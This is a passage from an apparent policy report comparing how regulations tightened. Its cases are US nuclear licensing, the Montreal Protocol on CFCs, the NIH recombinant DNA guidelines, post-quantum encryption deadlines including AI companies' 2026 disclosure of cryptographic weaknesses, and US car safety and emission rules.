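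The hearings damaged the AEC's reputation, and in 1974 Congress abolished the agency and gave its regulatory work to the new NRC. Critics had long complained that one agency should not both promote and police an industry. Nixon had also asked Congress for a new agency after the Arab oil embargo of 1973, but he wanted it to license nuclear plants faster.

### How much stricter did licensing become?

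Benson measured how long the AEC and NRC took to review applications and grouped the reactors by how far along they were when the court ruled on Calvert Cliffs.

| Reactor's position at the July 1971 ruling | Mean review for a construction permit | Mean review for an operating licence |
|---|---|---|
| Already approved | 14 months | 21 months |
| Application under review | 40 months | 46 months |
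| Application not yet filed | 33 months | 82 months |

The ruling seems to explain part of the jump. Construction permit applications already under review at the time took longest, and later applicants, who knew what the AEC would require, waited somewhat less. But construction permit reviews were already getting longer in the late 1960s, before the ruling, and operating licence reviews kept getting longer through the 1970s, long after the AEC had learned to write environmental statements.

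Reviews can take longer without becoming stricter. Between 1965 and 1970, the AEC's regulatory staff grew by about 50% while its licensing and inspection caseload grew by about 600%, so some applications waited in a queue.

Benson also counted regulatory guides, documents in which the staff explain how a company can satisfy the rules. The AEC issued the first in November 1970. New guides on the design and construction of plants peaked at 36 in 1973, and revisions peaked at 30 in 1978. Both slowed in 1979, perhaps because the accident took up the staff's time or because utilities had stopped proposing new reactors. The counts are only a rough measure of tightening, because the guides are not binding and Benson warns that many of the early ones may have explained rules that had existed for years.

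Benson then tested whether reactors that went through longer reviews ran more safely. From 1984, every plant had to report the same kinds of event to the NRC, such as an unplanned shutdown or a safety system failure. He compared 115 reactors from 1984 to 2020, adjusting for factors including age, size, the builder's experience and state politics. A 1% longer operating licence review was associated with about 0.4% fewer reported events. The average operating licence review nearly quadrupled in length after Calvert Cliffs, and at that rate a quadrupling would be associated with about 42% fewer events.

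Benson does not claim that the longer reviews caused the improvement. Review length was not randomly assigned, and utilities sometimes slowed their own projects when they were short of money or expected less demand. A cautious company might both take longer over its application and run its plant better. Conversely, regulators may have spent longest on badly built plants, which would hide some of the benefit of their scrutiny. Most of the reported events were minor, so fewer of them does not necessarily mean a lower chance of a meltdown.

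The length of the construction permit review made no detectable difference, nor did the number of documents that state governments filed in licensing cases. Benson suggests that the operating licence review mattered more because companies often hadn't finished designing a plant when they applied to build it. His method cannot measure the effect of the cooling criteria because they applied to every reactor, leaving no comparison group.

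### What did the stricter rules cost?

Charles Komanoff, an energy economist critical of the nuclear industry, calculated in *Power Plant Cost Escalation* (1981) that the cost of building a given amount of nuclear capacity rose by 142% between 1971 and 1978, after inflation. The increase for coal plants was 68%. He attributed most of the nuclear increase to stricter safety requirements, and thought regulators had good reason for them because, as the number of reactors grew, each one had to become safer to keep the total risk from growing.

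Bernard Cohen, a physicist who supported nuclear power, also blamed the rules but thought most of the added safety was not worth the money. In *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990), he reported that between the early and late 1970s, new requirements raised the steel needed for a plant of the same output by 41%, the concrete by 27%, the piping by 50% and the electrical cable by 36%. Labour costs rose too, partly because crews had to wait for revised designs or redo finished work. Construction time grew from about 7 years in 1971 to 12 in 1980, so utilities paid more interest. Cohen concluded that regulatory changes had quadrupled the cost of a plant, not counting inflation.

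Eash-Gates and colleagues gave regulation a smaller role in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (2020). They found that more than half of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs outside the standard reactor hardware, such as supervising workers. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, but they attributed only part of that rise to safety rules. At recent plants, labour productivity was as little as one-thirteenth of what the industry had expected.

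The two sides disagree less than they first seem to. Komanoff's figures stop in 1978, only two years after those of Eash-Gates and colleagues begin, so the causes may have changed. Regulation can also affect soft costs. A company may hire more supervisors because inspectors want better records, or pay its engineers to redraw a plant because a rule has changed.

The timing of stricter rules also affected their cost. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technology, pointed out in *Nuclear Power in an Age of Uncertainty* (1984) that the industry committed itself to large reactors before it had completed any. Changes that were expensive to make in existing plants would have been much cheaper to include in new designs. The office also found that several utilities had kept to their budgets and schedules under the same regulatory procedures. Stricter rules probably raised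 costs considerably, but their share of the increase is still uncertain, and some of the expense came from applying them to plants already designed or built.

### Was there really no disaster?

The best-known accident of the period before Three Mile Island is the Browns Ferry fire of March 1975, which alerted the NRC to the danger that a single fault can disable a safety system and its backups together. But the fire came too late to explain the Calvert Cliffs ruling, the cooling criteria or the 1973 peak in new guides. It may have contributed to the revisions of the late 1970s, and it led to the fire rules of 1980.

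Earlier accidents had little influence. In October 1966 loose pieces of metal blocked the coolant in the Fermi breeder reactor near Detroit, and two of its fuel assemblies partly melted. The advisory committee was already debating meltdown, and Walker judges that the accident had no major effect on its deliberations because the reactor was much smaller and had an entirely different design. In January 1961 three operators died at a small army reactor in Idaho after someone pulled a control rod too far out by hand, which has little to do with a loss of coolant.

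After a wave of terrorist attacks in the early 1970s, including the murder of Israeli athletes at the 1972 Olympics, the AEC and then the NRC strengthened their requirements for guarding plants and transporting nuclear material. Because disasters outside the industry influenced these changes, they should not count as tightening without a disaster.

The cooling criteria should count, but regulators did not act on technical evidence alone. Opponents rarely won an argument over a particular plant. Benson cites a 1979 study of construction permit hearings by Linda Cohen, which found that officials rejected or set aside 89 of 103 substantive objections. Yet permits took about 11 months longer when someone raised an objection about accident safety. Cohen concluded that most of the delay came from the regulators' own doubts about reactor safety, and that opponents' procedural tricks mostly failed.

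Opponents had more effect when they could make inaction expensive for a company or an agency. Cooling towers let plants avoid discharging hot water into rivers, but utilities at first refused to build them because they cost money and reduced a plant's output. By 1971 most new plants on inland waters included cooling systems, because lawsuits, delays and bad publicity had become more expensive than the equipment.

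It is hard to say what the AEC would have done without this pressure. The AEC drew up the interim criteria before the Idaho results were widely known, so a scientific warning was nearly enough for that step, although the agency also wanted to settle the matter before critics could use it. The stricter final version came only after the public hearings. By the end of 1974, the AEC had lost in court and Congress had voted to abolish it. Baumgartner and Jones date the collapse of the industry's policy monopoly to that year.

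### The rewrite that began in 2025

On May 23, 2025, President Trump ordered an overhaul of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's regulations, according to the preamble to the commission's *NRC Reviews of Reactor Designs Previously Authorized by U.S. Department of Energy*. The purpose was to license reactors faster, and no accident or safety finding prompted the order.

The NRC had proposed most of the new rules by September 2026. The *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules*, from the advocacy group Nuclear Innovation Alliance, lists eight with comment periods in July and August alone. One proposal runs to 553 pages, and *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes it as possibly the most consequential in a generation. Another would rewrite the NRC's procedures under the environmental law at issue in Calvert Cliffs (Patel, 2026, *NRC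 Targets Faster Nuclear Licensing With NEPA Streamlining Proposal*). In September the NRC proposed a further overhaul that would cover both existing and new plants (gHale, 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*).

The NRC had adopted much less by early December. On October 22 it finished its first major change to the reactor regulations under the order, less than seven months after proposing it. Companies may now support an application with test data from demonstration reactors run by the Departments of Energy and War, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). They must still meet all of the NRC's requirements and identify any differences between the demonstration reactor and their own. The rule may shorten reviews, but it does not itself lower the standard.

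A rule that the NRC announced on November 12 is closer to loosening than tightening. It narrows the role of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which warned about meltdown in 1966, to safety-significant issues such as "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026), the committee's chairman supports the change, and the NRC argues that it focuses the experts where they are most useful. Gayed (2026), in the investor newsletter article *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums*, counts 85 licence renewals that would no longer need the committee's review.

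The committee's history gives some reason for concern about the new rule. The committee took up meltdown while reviewing Dresden III, a reactor that copied an approved design and would hardly have qualified as novel. The rule does let the committee examine emerging safety issues, but in 1966 the issue emerged because members were reviewing an ordinary application. The NRC issued the change as a direct final rule, a form agencies use when they expect no serious opposition and normally withdraw if they receive any. The public had until December 17 to comment.

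## When has a scientific warning been enough?

The AEC's first response to its reactor cooling tests was almost entirely a response to a scientific warning, but there are clearer examples. In 1987 governments agreed to halve their use of chemicals that scientists suspected of destroying the ozone layer, and five years later they agreed to end it almost completely. In 1976 the US government restricted genetic experiments that had never made anyone ill. The US government is now replacing the encryption on its own computers because a quantum computer could break it, although nobody is known to have built one powerful enough. In 2026 AI companies gave the government a second reason to hurry.

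### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) don't burn, poison people or react with much. Manufacturers put them in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, and used them to clean electronics. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued in *Nature* that their stability was dangerous. Nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light splits them and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone and emerges from the reactions unchanged, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. The ozone layer blocks most of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

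Molina and Rowland inferred the loss of ozone from laboratory chemistry before anyone had observed it. Even so, many Americans stopped buying spray cans, which accounted for about half of the country's CFC use. In March 1978, just under four years after the warning, federal agencies banned CFCs from nearly all spray cans. Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps. The ban was cheap because companies could switch to other propellants or to pumps.

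Then progress stalled. The CFCs in refrigerators, foam and electronics had no such easy replacement, and DuPont, the largest producer, cut back its search for substitutes around 1980. The predicted damage also kept changing. The US National Academy of Sciences put the eventual loss of ozone at about 7% in 1976, more than 16% in 1979 and only 2 to 4% in 1984. The Environmental Protection Agency proposed wider limits in 1980 but let the proposal lapse. In March 1985 governments signed a convention in Vienna that committed them to research and cooperation but did not limit any chemical.

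Two months later, Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station at Halley Bay had fallen by more than a third since the 1960s. No model had predicted this "ozone hole".

On September 16, 1987, about two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol. Industrial countries had to freeze their use of five CFCs at the 1986 level from 1989, then cut it to 80% of that level from 1993 and 50% from 1998. They also had to freeze their use of halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers. Developing countries that used little of these chemicals could delay the limits by ten years.

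The negotiators expected to get some of this wrong, so they planned for revision. Article 6 required the parties to reassess the limits in 1990 and at least every four years afterwards, and to convene panels of experts at least a year before each assessment. Article 2 allowed them to adjust the size and timing of the cuts for any chemical already on the list. If they could not reach consensus, a two-thirds majority could decide, provided it accounted for at least half of the parties' total consumption. Six months after formal notice, an adjustment bound every party without ratification, even those that had voted against it. Adding a chemical still required an amendment, which bound only the countries that ratified it.

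The parties used these clauses almost at once. In March 1988 a large panel of scientists organised by NASA reported strong evidence that CFCs were the main cause of the hole. It also found that ozone had fallen by about 2 or 3% since 1969 over the northern latitudes where most people in industrial countries live. In London in June 1990, the parties agreed to end CFC use in industrial countries by 2000. New measurements then showed ozone losses in spring and summer, when people spend more time outdoors. In Copenhagen in November 1992, the parties brought the date forward to 1996, with exceptions for a few essential uses. Just over five years earlier, they had promised to halve CFC use by 1998.

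### DuPont, substitutes and trade

American companies had disputed the hypothesis that CFCs deplete the ozone layer, but by 1986 they had reasons to accept an international limit. An environmental group had sued the Environmental Protection Agency, which now had to decide on a court timetable whether to regulate CFCs. If the United States acted alone, its producers would lose business to European rivals. In September 1986 an industry alliance endorsed a limit on the growth of CFC use worldwide.

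DuPont said it could have substitutes for CFCs ready in about five years if there was a market for them. The substitutes would cost several times as much, so few customers would buy them while CFCs were freely available. Regulation would create the market, and DuPont had the research to compete in it. In a 1997 article on DuPont's strategy, James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argue that this commercial interest helps explain why the company came to support controls.

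The science mattered to DuPont too. In early March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, told three senators that the evidence did not call for dramatic cuts in CFCs. The NASA panel reported less than two weeks later, and before the end of the month DuPont announced that it would stop making them, though its commercial position had not changed in those three weeks.

The regulators' cost test, which delayed the rules for trains and fuel tanks, favoured this rule. In 1987 the Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol's benefits to the United States would be more than a hundred times its costs, mostly because it would prevent deaths from skin cancer. The estimate was very uncertain because it extended more than a century into the future, but even with a large error, the benefits would still have exceeded the costs.

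The protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed out. From 1990, parties had to stop importing CFCs from those countries, and later they had to stop exporting CFCs to them and importing products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators, from them. A country that stayed out to keep selling CFCs would have lost its best markets. Developing countries still objected to the expense of switching, so in London the industrial countries set up a fund to help pay for it. Every member of the United Nations has since joined the protocol.

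The first group of substitutes for CFCs also damaged ozone, though much less, and the parties agreed in Copenhagen on a schedule for phasing them out. Another group did not damage the ozone layer but warmed the climate, and the parties agreed in 2016 to reduce them.

### Was the ozone hole a disaster?

The timing suggests the ozone hole had a large effect. In March 1985 governments could not agree on any limit, and 30 months later they agreed to halve CFC use. The hole was also easy to picture, and the public already associated ultraviolet light with cancer. Someone who believes rules need a shock to tighten could argue that the hole was one.

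But Richard Benedick, who led the American delegation, recalled in *Ozone Diplomacy* that the negotiators deliberately set the hole aside because nobody had established its cause. They relied on models in which continued growth in CFC use would eventually thin the ozone layer everywhere. The aircraft measurements that linked the hole to chlorine came from flights in August and September 1987, and scientists announced the first results two weeks after the signing.

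Benedick's account doesn't rule out that the ozone hole influenced voters or the politicians who instructed the delegates. Still, the hole does not meet the definition of a disaster. It returned every spring over a nearly empty continent and caused no identifiable deaths. Its discovery was a finding about the state of the atmosphere, so it counts as a scientific warning, though an unusually dramatic one. The American ban on CFCs in most spray cans came seven years before anyone reported the hole, so at least that step did not depend on the shock of the discovery.

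The Montreal Protocol came 13 years after the 1974 hypothesis and 28 months after the discovery of the ozone hole. The second figure falls within this report's five-year cutoff for a fast change, but it leaves out a decade in which governments already knew the theory, had a partial ban on CFCs and were arguing about the remaining uses.

The tighter rules on CFCs have lasted. World use of CFCs has fallen by about 99%, and in 2023 a United Nations panel expected ozone over most of the world to return to its 1980 level by about 2040. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since 2012, and other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again soon afterwards. Scientists collect air samples all over the world, and these can reveal illegal production.

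### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. They could then put this recombinant DNA into bacteria, which copied it as they multiplied. They usually used *Escherichia coli*, which lives in the human gut. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to give these bacteria DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents. He postponed the experiment after colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped and infected people.

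In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. Several of the signatories wanted to do such work themselves. The group also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to write guidelines.

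Their warning was weaker than the one about ozone. They plausibly feared that a quickly spreading technique could cause harm, but they had not measured any harm or worked out how it would happen. Scientists still appear to have respected the moratorium.

About 150 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide how to resume recombinant DNA experiments. Some thought the danger was imaginary and resented any restriction. Near the end, lawyers reminded the participants that they could be liable if a laboratory worker fell ill, which seems to have made them take the decision more seriously. They agreed that most experiments could go ahead with precautions that matched their estimated risk, and that a few should wait.

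The NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976, 23 months after the letter. They set four levels of physical containment:

- At P1, researchers followed ordinary good laboratory practice.
- P2 added limits on who could enter and more care to avoid releasing droplets into the air.
- P3 required a specially built laboratory in which air flowed inward, so that germs would not drift out.
- P4 was for the most dangerous work. Researchers handled the material in sealed cabinets, entered through airlocks and showered on the way out.

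The guidelines combined these levels with biological containment, which meant using bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The lowest grade, EK1, was K-12, a strain of *E. coli* that laboratories had grown for decades. EK2 was a weakened version, of which no more than one cell in 100 million should survive in natural conditions. For EK3, researchers had to confirm this survival limit with tests in animals. The NIH also banned some experiments, including most work with the DNA of highly dangerous germs, any deliberate release into the environment, and cultures larger than ten litres.

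The guidelines bound scientists who took NIH money, and the penalty for breaking them was losing that money. Companies could choose whether to follow them. In 1977, Congress considered more than a dozen bills that would have extended the rules to everyone, but passed none. Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped the riskier experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for several months, then allowed them under its own ordinance.

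### Why the DNA guidelines were relaxed

The NIH began relaxing the guidelines in December 1978, when it exempted about a third of experiments and lowered the containment level for many others. In 1980 it moved most work with K-12 to the lowest level. By 1982 it had replaced the prohibitions with case-by-case review, although its advisory committee decided against making the guidelines voluntary.

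Much of the justification came from a June 1977 meeting of infectious disease specialists in Falmouth, Massachusetts. The E. coli strain K-12 had lived in laboratories since the 1920s and had lost much of its ability to live anywhere else. When British researchers had volunteers swallow it, it disappeared from their guts within days. Other scientists had tried and failed to make K-12 cause disease by giving it genes from harmful bacteria. The chairman, Sherwood Gorbach, wrote to the NIH that the participants agreed that inserting foreign DNA could not turn K-12 into an epidemic germ. The following January, a meeting on viruses in Ascot, England, concluded that viral DNA inside K-12 was generally less dangerous than the virus itself.

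The NIH also arranged a direct test. Malcolm Martin, Wallace Rowe and colleagues put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily, into K-12 and then fed or injected the bacteria into mice. In papers published in 1979, they reported that the living bacteria almost never caused an infection. Some injections of purified recombinant material did infect mice, but far less readily than the virus.

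Critics answered that the NIH was drawing broad conclusions from narrow evidence. The Falmouth participants had mainly discussed whether K-12 could start an epidemic, which left open whether it could harm a laboratory worker or pass new genes to hardier bacteria in the gut. Some participants complained that Gorbach's letter made the meeting sound more reassuring than it had been. Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon argued in *Nature* in 1979 that the polyoma tests had found a possible new route of infection, since some of the recombinant material was infectious. The historian Susan Wright, in *Molecular Politics* (1994), put more weight on politics. In her account, biologists wanted to fend off legislation, and universities and new companies such as Genentech wanted to move quickly, partly for fear of foreign competition.

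Wright is probably correct that these interests affected how readily the NIH accepted the evidence. But the evidence was better than what had supported the original rules, and it answered the most alarming question. In the decades since, nobody has identified an epidemic that began with this kind of research. That record supports the decision to relax the rules, but it is less useful for judging the 1976 rules, which the NIH wrote before anyone had done the tests.

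The guidelines tightly restricted ordinary experiments for only about three years, but the structure they created has lasted. Universities set up local biosafety committees to review experiments, and laboratories still grade containment on a four-level scale.

### Replacing encryption before a quantum computer exists

Public-key cryptography lets two computers with no prior contact agree on a secret key over an open network. It also produces digital signatures, which show that a message or software update came from the right sender. The older methods, such as RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, depend on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in a practical amount of time. In 1994, Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could solve them.

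No computer of that size is known to exist, but an adversary can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them if one is built. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets cryptographic standards for civilian agencies, asked for replacement algorithms in 2016 and published the first three standards in August 2024. Engineers call them post-quantum because they should resist both quantum computers and ordinary ones.

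Joe Biden's 2022 presidential memorandum, *Promoting United States Leadership in Quantum Computing*, set a goal of removing as much of the quantum risk as feasible by 2035. NIST then drafted a schedule for retiring the old algorithms, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*. In the schedule's table, as reproduced by NAESB, a standards body for the energy industry, NIST discourages the weaker versions of the old key-exchange methods after 2030 and forbids all versions after 2035. NIST had earlier planned to forbid the weaker versions in 2030, but it relaxed that deadline so that organisations could move straight to the new algorithms and meet the 2035 deadline.

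President Trump's executive order *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (White House, 2026) tightened the schedule for the most important systems on June 22, 2026. Two days later, the director of the Office of Management and Budget turned the order into instructions for civilian agencies in *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026). National security systems, which handle classified and military information, follow a separate schedule.

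| US government systems | What must switch | Date |
|---|---|---|
| New purchases for national security systems | All public-key algorithms | From January 1, 2027 |
| Civilian systems of high value or high impact | Key exchange | By the end of 2030 |
| Civilian systems of high value or high impact | Digital signatures | By the end of 2031 |
| Other civilian systems | Everything that remains | By 2035 |

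Vought restated Biden's general goal in almost the same words but with a date five years earlier. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) described the order as moving the federal deadline from 2035 to 2030, but ordinary systems still have until 2035. The order also told officials to draft a rule requiring government contractors to comply with NIST's standards by the end of 2030.

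Progress in quantum computing was the main reason for hurrying. Google's *Quantum frontiers may be closer than they appear* set a target of 2029 for the company, citing better hardware, better error correction and new estimates of how large a machine would need to be.

### The weaknesses that AI companies found

On December 2, 2026, the NSA, the US agency responsible for protecting national security systems, and two other federal cybersecurity offices said in a joint statement that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat" but wanted government and industry to upgrade quickly. The same day, the NSA separately told the owners and suppliers of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum algorithms, according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*.

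Three days later, two of the companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, identified themselves in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). They said their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the government but did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They said the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards or immediately threaten the public.

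Both companies had expected to take several more years to switch their own systems, but now plan to finish by mid-2027 and to convert the most critical systems before then. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, had already moved its deadline from 2029 to 2027 (Cloudflare 2026). Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), signed by a larger group including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, supported the government's call but set no common date.

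By December 5 the tightening had come mostly from companies, and it applied to their own systems. The NSA's call was advice, its rule for new purchases was already due to take effect on January 1, and the civilian deadlines had not moved since June. The lag between discovery and tightening is impossible to calculate because Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding the exact dates of their discoveries, but it was probably short, since both companies place the discoveries "in recent months".

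This warning is harder for outsiders to judge than the one about ozone, for which Farman's team published measurements that other scientists could check. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) complained that NIST had named no algorithms and given no technical details, and that the experts who knew more had promised to keep quiet. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, Geller (2026) reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, although they too advised businesses to move quickly.

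The public advice was also hard to reconcile. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, who had received a briefing and told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. Yet Matishak and Martin report that the NSA's guidance still accepts a large version of RSA as a stopgap for systems that cannot switch yet. Both may be sensible, since a weakness can justify leaving an algorithm within a year or two without making it useless today. The warning also has some independent support. Two companies separately found weaknesses, and British officials confirmed that there was a new discovery.

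There is some doubt about the new standards too. On November 30 Anthropic had published separate research on lattices, the mathematical structures behind two of the three standards. Otto reports that the work does not break either one in practice, but that it left the company "somewhat less confident" in their mathematics over the long run. The third standard does not depend on lattices. In case a new algorithm proves weak, Vought's instructions let agencies combine it with an old one, so that an attacker has to break both. They also require agencies to build systems in which they can replace an algorithm without replacing everything around it.

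### What helped the warnings succeed

People seem to have acted faster when they could measure the hazard. Support for limits on CFCs weakened while the predicted loss of ozone was shrinking, and recovered when instruments recorded an actual loss. Shor's result was mathematically certain, but nobody could say when a suitable quantum computer would exist, and 28 years passed before the US government set a target date. In 2026, after researchers had found specific weaknesses, Anthropic, OpenAI and Cloudflare cut years from their schedules. Measurement was not essential, since biologists restricted their own work on little more than a suspicion. The NIH loosened the rules after researchers measured the hazard.

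In all three cases the people who had to act also knew what to do. Companies could replace the CFC propellant in spray cans immediately, and they did so years before they replaced CFCs in refrigerators. Laboratories already had sealed cabinets for handling dangerous germs. The new encryption standards existed because NIST had spent eight years choosing them in response to a different threat. If AI companies had found the same weaknesses in 2015, there would have been no approved replacement.

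The rules also had to bind only a few organizations. A small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and a single agency paid for much of American molecular biology. Cloud companies and browser makers can change the encryption on a large part of the web by updating their own software, and browser makers have used their position in a similar way to shorten the lifetimes of web certificates. They have far less control over the equipment in power stations, cars and hospitals, where the old algorithms will probably last longest.

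Carbon dioxide makes a rough comparison with CFCs. In 1979 a National Academy of Sciences panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5 degrees Celsius, a range that held up well for decades. The evidence was at least as good as the evidence about CFCs at the time. But nearly every business and household burned fossil fuels, and there was no cheap substitute. The 1992 climate convention set no binding limits on emissions. The Kyoto Protocol did, but the United States never ratified it. The comparison suggests that whether a cheap substitute exists and how many actors have to change matter more than the quality of the warning, though a handful of cases can't establish that.

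The Montreal Protocol and the NIH guidelines, both adopted in response to scientific warnings, provided for regular revision in light of new evidence. The new evidence on CFCs was worse than expected, and the limits became much stricter within five years. The NIH used the same kind of process to remove most of its restrictions on recombinant DNA when the evidence proved more reassuring than expected.

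## When have continuing deaths and illness been enough?

People worried about CFCs and recombinant DNA mainly because of harm they might cause later. Road crashes, car exhaust, leaded petrol and vinyl chloride (a gas used to make plastic) were already killing people or making them ill when American authorities tightened the rules on them. None of these harms came from a single event. Once Congress or an agency seriously took up a problem, a new rule could follow within months. By then the harm had often gone on for decades, and companies sometimes took many more years to comply.

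### Car safety

Deaths on American roads rose from about 36,000 in 1961 to about 47,000 in 1965. Carmakers and most officials blamed bad driving. Crash researchers pointed out that many people died because they hit a rigid steering column or a hard dashboard, or were thrown out when a door burst open. A House subcommittee had begun hearings on traffic safety in 1956. In 1964 Congress ordered safety standards, but only for cars the government bought.

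Senator Abraham Ribicoff of Connecticut opened new hearings in March 1965. That July, General Motors (GM) told the senators it had spent about $1.25 million on outside safety research the year before, when its profit was $1.7 billion. In November Ralph Nader, a lawyer who had helped Ribicoff's staff, published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, arguing that carmakers were knowingly selling dangerous designs. His best-known example was GM's Chevrolet Corvair, whose rear suspension, he said, made it prone to rolling over.

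GM hired private detectives to find information that would discredit Nader. According to *Unsafe at Any Algorithm*, an essay on how industries resist safety rules, the detectives asked his acquaintances about his sex life and politics, and arranged for women to approach him in public. On March 22, 1966, GM's president apologised to Ribicoff's subcommittee in front of television cameras. Both chambers of Congress then passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act without a dissenting vote, and President Johnson signed it on September 9.

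The act gave the federal government power to set standards for all new cars and obliged manufacturers to tell owners about defects. It set a deadline of January 31, 1967, for the first standards, and officials issued 20 that day. Most applied to cars built from January 1968. The standards required seat belts, steering columns that collapse in a crash, padded dashboards, stronger door latches and brakes that still work if one hydraulic circuit fails. Officials met the deadline because Congress had told them to start from existing standards, including the government's purchasing rules and the industry's own engineering practice.

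The act came nine months after Nader's book, 18 months after Ribicoff's first hearing and ten years after the first House hearings. No crash prompted it. The final push was a scandal over how GM had treated a critic, from which the public learned nothing new about how dangerous cars were. Kingdon's account fits this well, with a worsening death toll in the background and a "little push" at the end.

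Deaths per mile driven have fallen by roughly 80% since 1966, though better roads and emergency medicine account for some of the decline. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers of safer cars took more risks, which cancelled out the benefit. Most later studies still found a reduction in deaths. In 2015 the federal road safety agency estimated that vehicle safety technology had saved about 600,000 lives since 1960.

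Later steps were harder for the agency. It first proposed requiring airbags or similar automatic protection in 1969, but *Unsafe at Any Algorithm* dates the airbag requirement for all new passenger cars to 1998.

### Car exhaust

The chemist Arie Haagen-Smit showed in Los Angeles in the early 1950s that hydrocarbons and nitrogen oxides from vehicle exhaust react in sunlight to form smog. Carbon monoxide, the third main pollutant in exhaust, is directly poisonous. The first national exhaust limits applied to 1968 models. President Nixon signed much stricter limits into law on December 31, 1970, eight months after millions of Americans took part in the first Earth Day.

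The 1970 law required 90% cuts in hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide by the 1975 model year and in nitrogen oxides by 1976. Congress based the cuts on what healthy air would require and knew that the necessary technology did not yet exist, according to *Regulatory Background on the U.S. Mobile Source Emission Control Program*, a history from MECA, the trade association for makers of emission controls. *Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry* (Johnson, 2016) treats the law as technology-forcing regulation, in which a government sets a target that industry cannot yet meet and expects it to find a way.

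The main answer was the catalytic converter, a canister in the exhaust pipe with a thin coating of platinum or a similar metal inside. On the hot metal, hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide combine with oxygen to form water and carbon dioxide. Nitrogen oxides need the opposite reaction, in which the catalyst removes oxygen from them. One converter can do both only if the engine keeps the ratio of air to fuel almost exactly right, which carmakers could not do until they had oxygen sensors and electronic controls.

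The law allowed the administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to suspend the limits for one year. Five manufacturers asked for a suspension, and the administrator, William Ruckelshaus, refused in 1972. An appeals court told him to reconsider. In EPA's *Decision of the Administrator* (April 11, 1973), he granted the extra year for hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide, partly because he feared disruption if every company fitted converters to every car at once. Robert Fri, the acting administrator after Ruckelshaus left, suspended the nitrogen oxide limit that July. Congress postponed the limits again in 1974, during the oil crisis, and the EPA did so in 1975 because it feared converters would emit sulphuric acid. In 1977 Congress wrote a new schedule and relaxed the nitrogen oxide limit.

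EPA's *Milestones* gives the original limits and deadlines. The last column shows when new cars finally had to meet the original figures.

| Pollutant | Limit in the 1970 law (grams per mile) | Original model year | Model year it took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 0.41 | 1975 | 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 | 1975 | 1981, with waivers for some models until 1983 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 | 1976 | 1994 to 1996, in stages |

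Congress adopted the limits quickly, but carmakers met them between five and twenty years late. The first deadline still brought large cuts. For 1975 Ruckelshaus set interim national limits of 1.5 grams of hydrocarbons and 15 grams of carbon monoxide per mile, about 63% and 56% below the 1970 levels, and most new American cars had converters that year. A count of laws would date the whole 90% tightening to 1970, although new cars achieved a little over half of it in 1975 and the rest in the 1980s and 1990s.

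It is hard to say whether an easier target would have worked better. The carmakers could fairly complain that Congress had set a date without knowing whether anyone could meet it. But in late 1972 the EPA tested a small Honda with a redesigned engine and found that it met the 1975 limits without a converter. A target that the big American companies already considered easy would probably have given them little reason to fit converters by 1975.

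### Leaded petrol

Refiners had added lead to petrol since the 1920s to stop engines from knocking, but lead coats the catalyst in a catalytic converter and ruins it. The EPA therefore required most large filling stations to sell unleaded petrol from July 1974.

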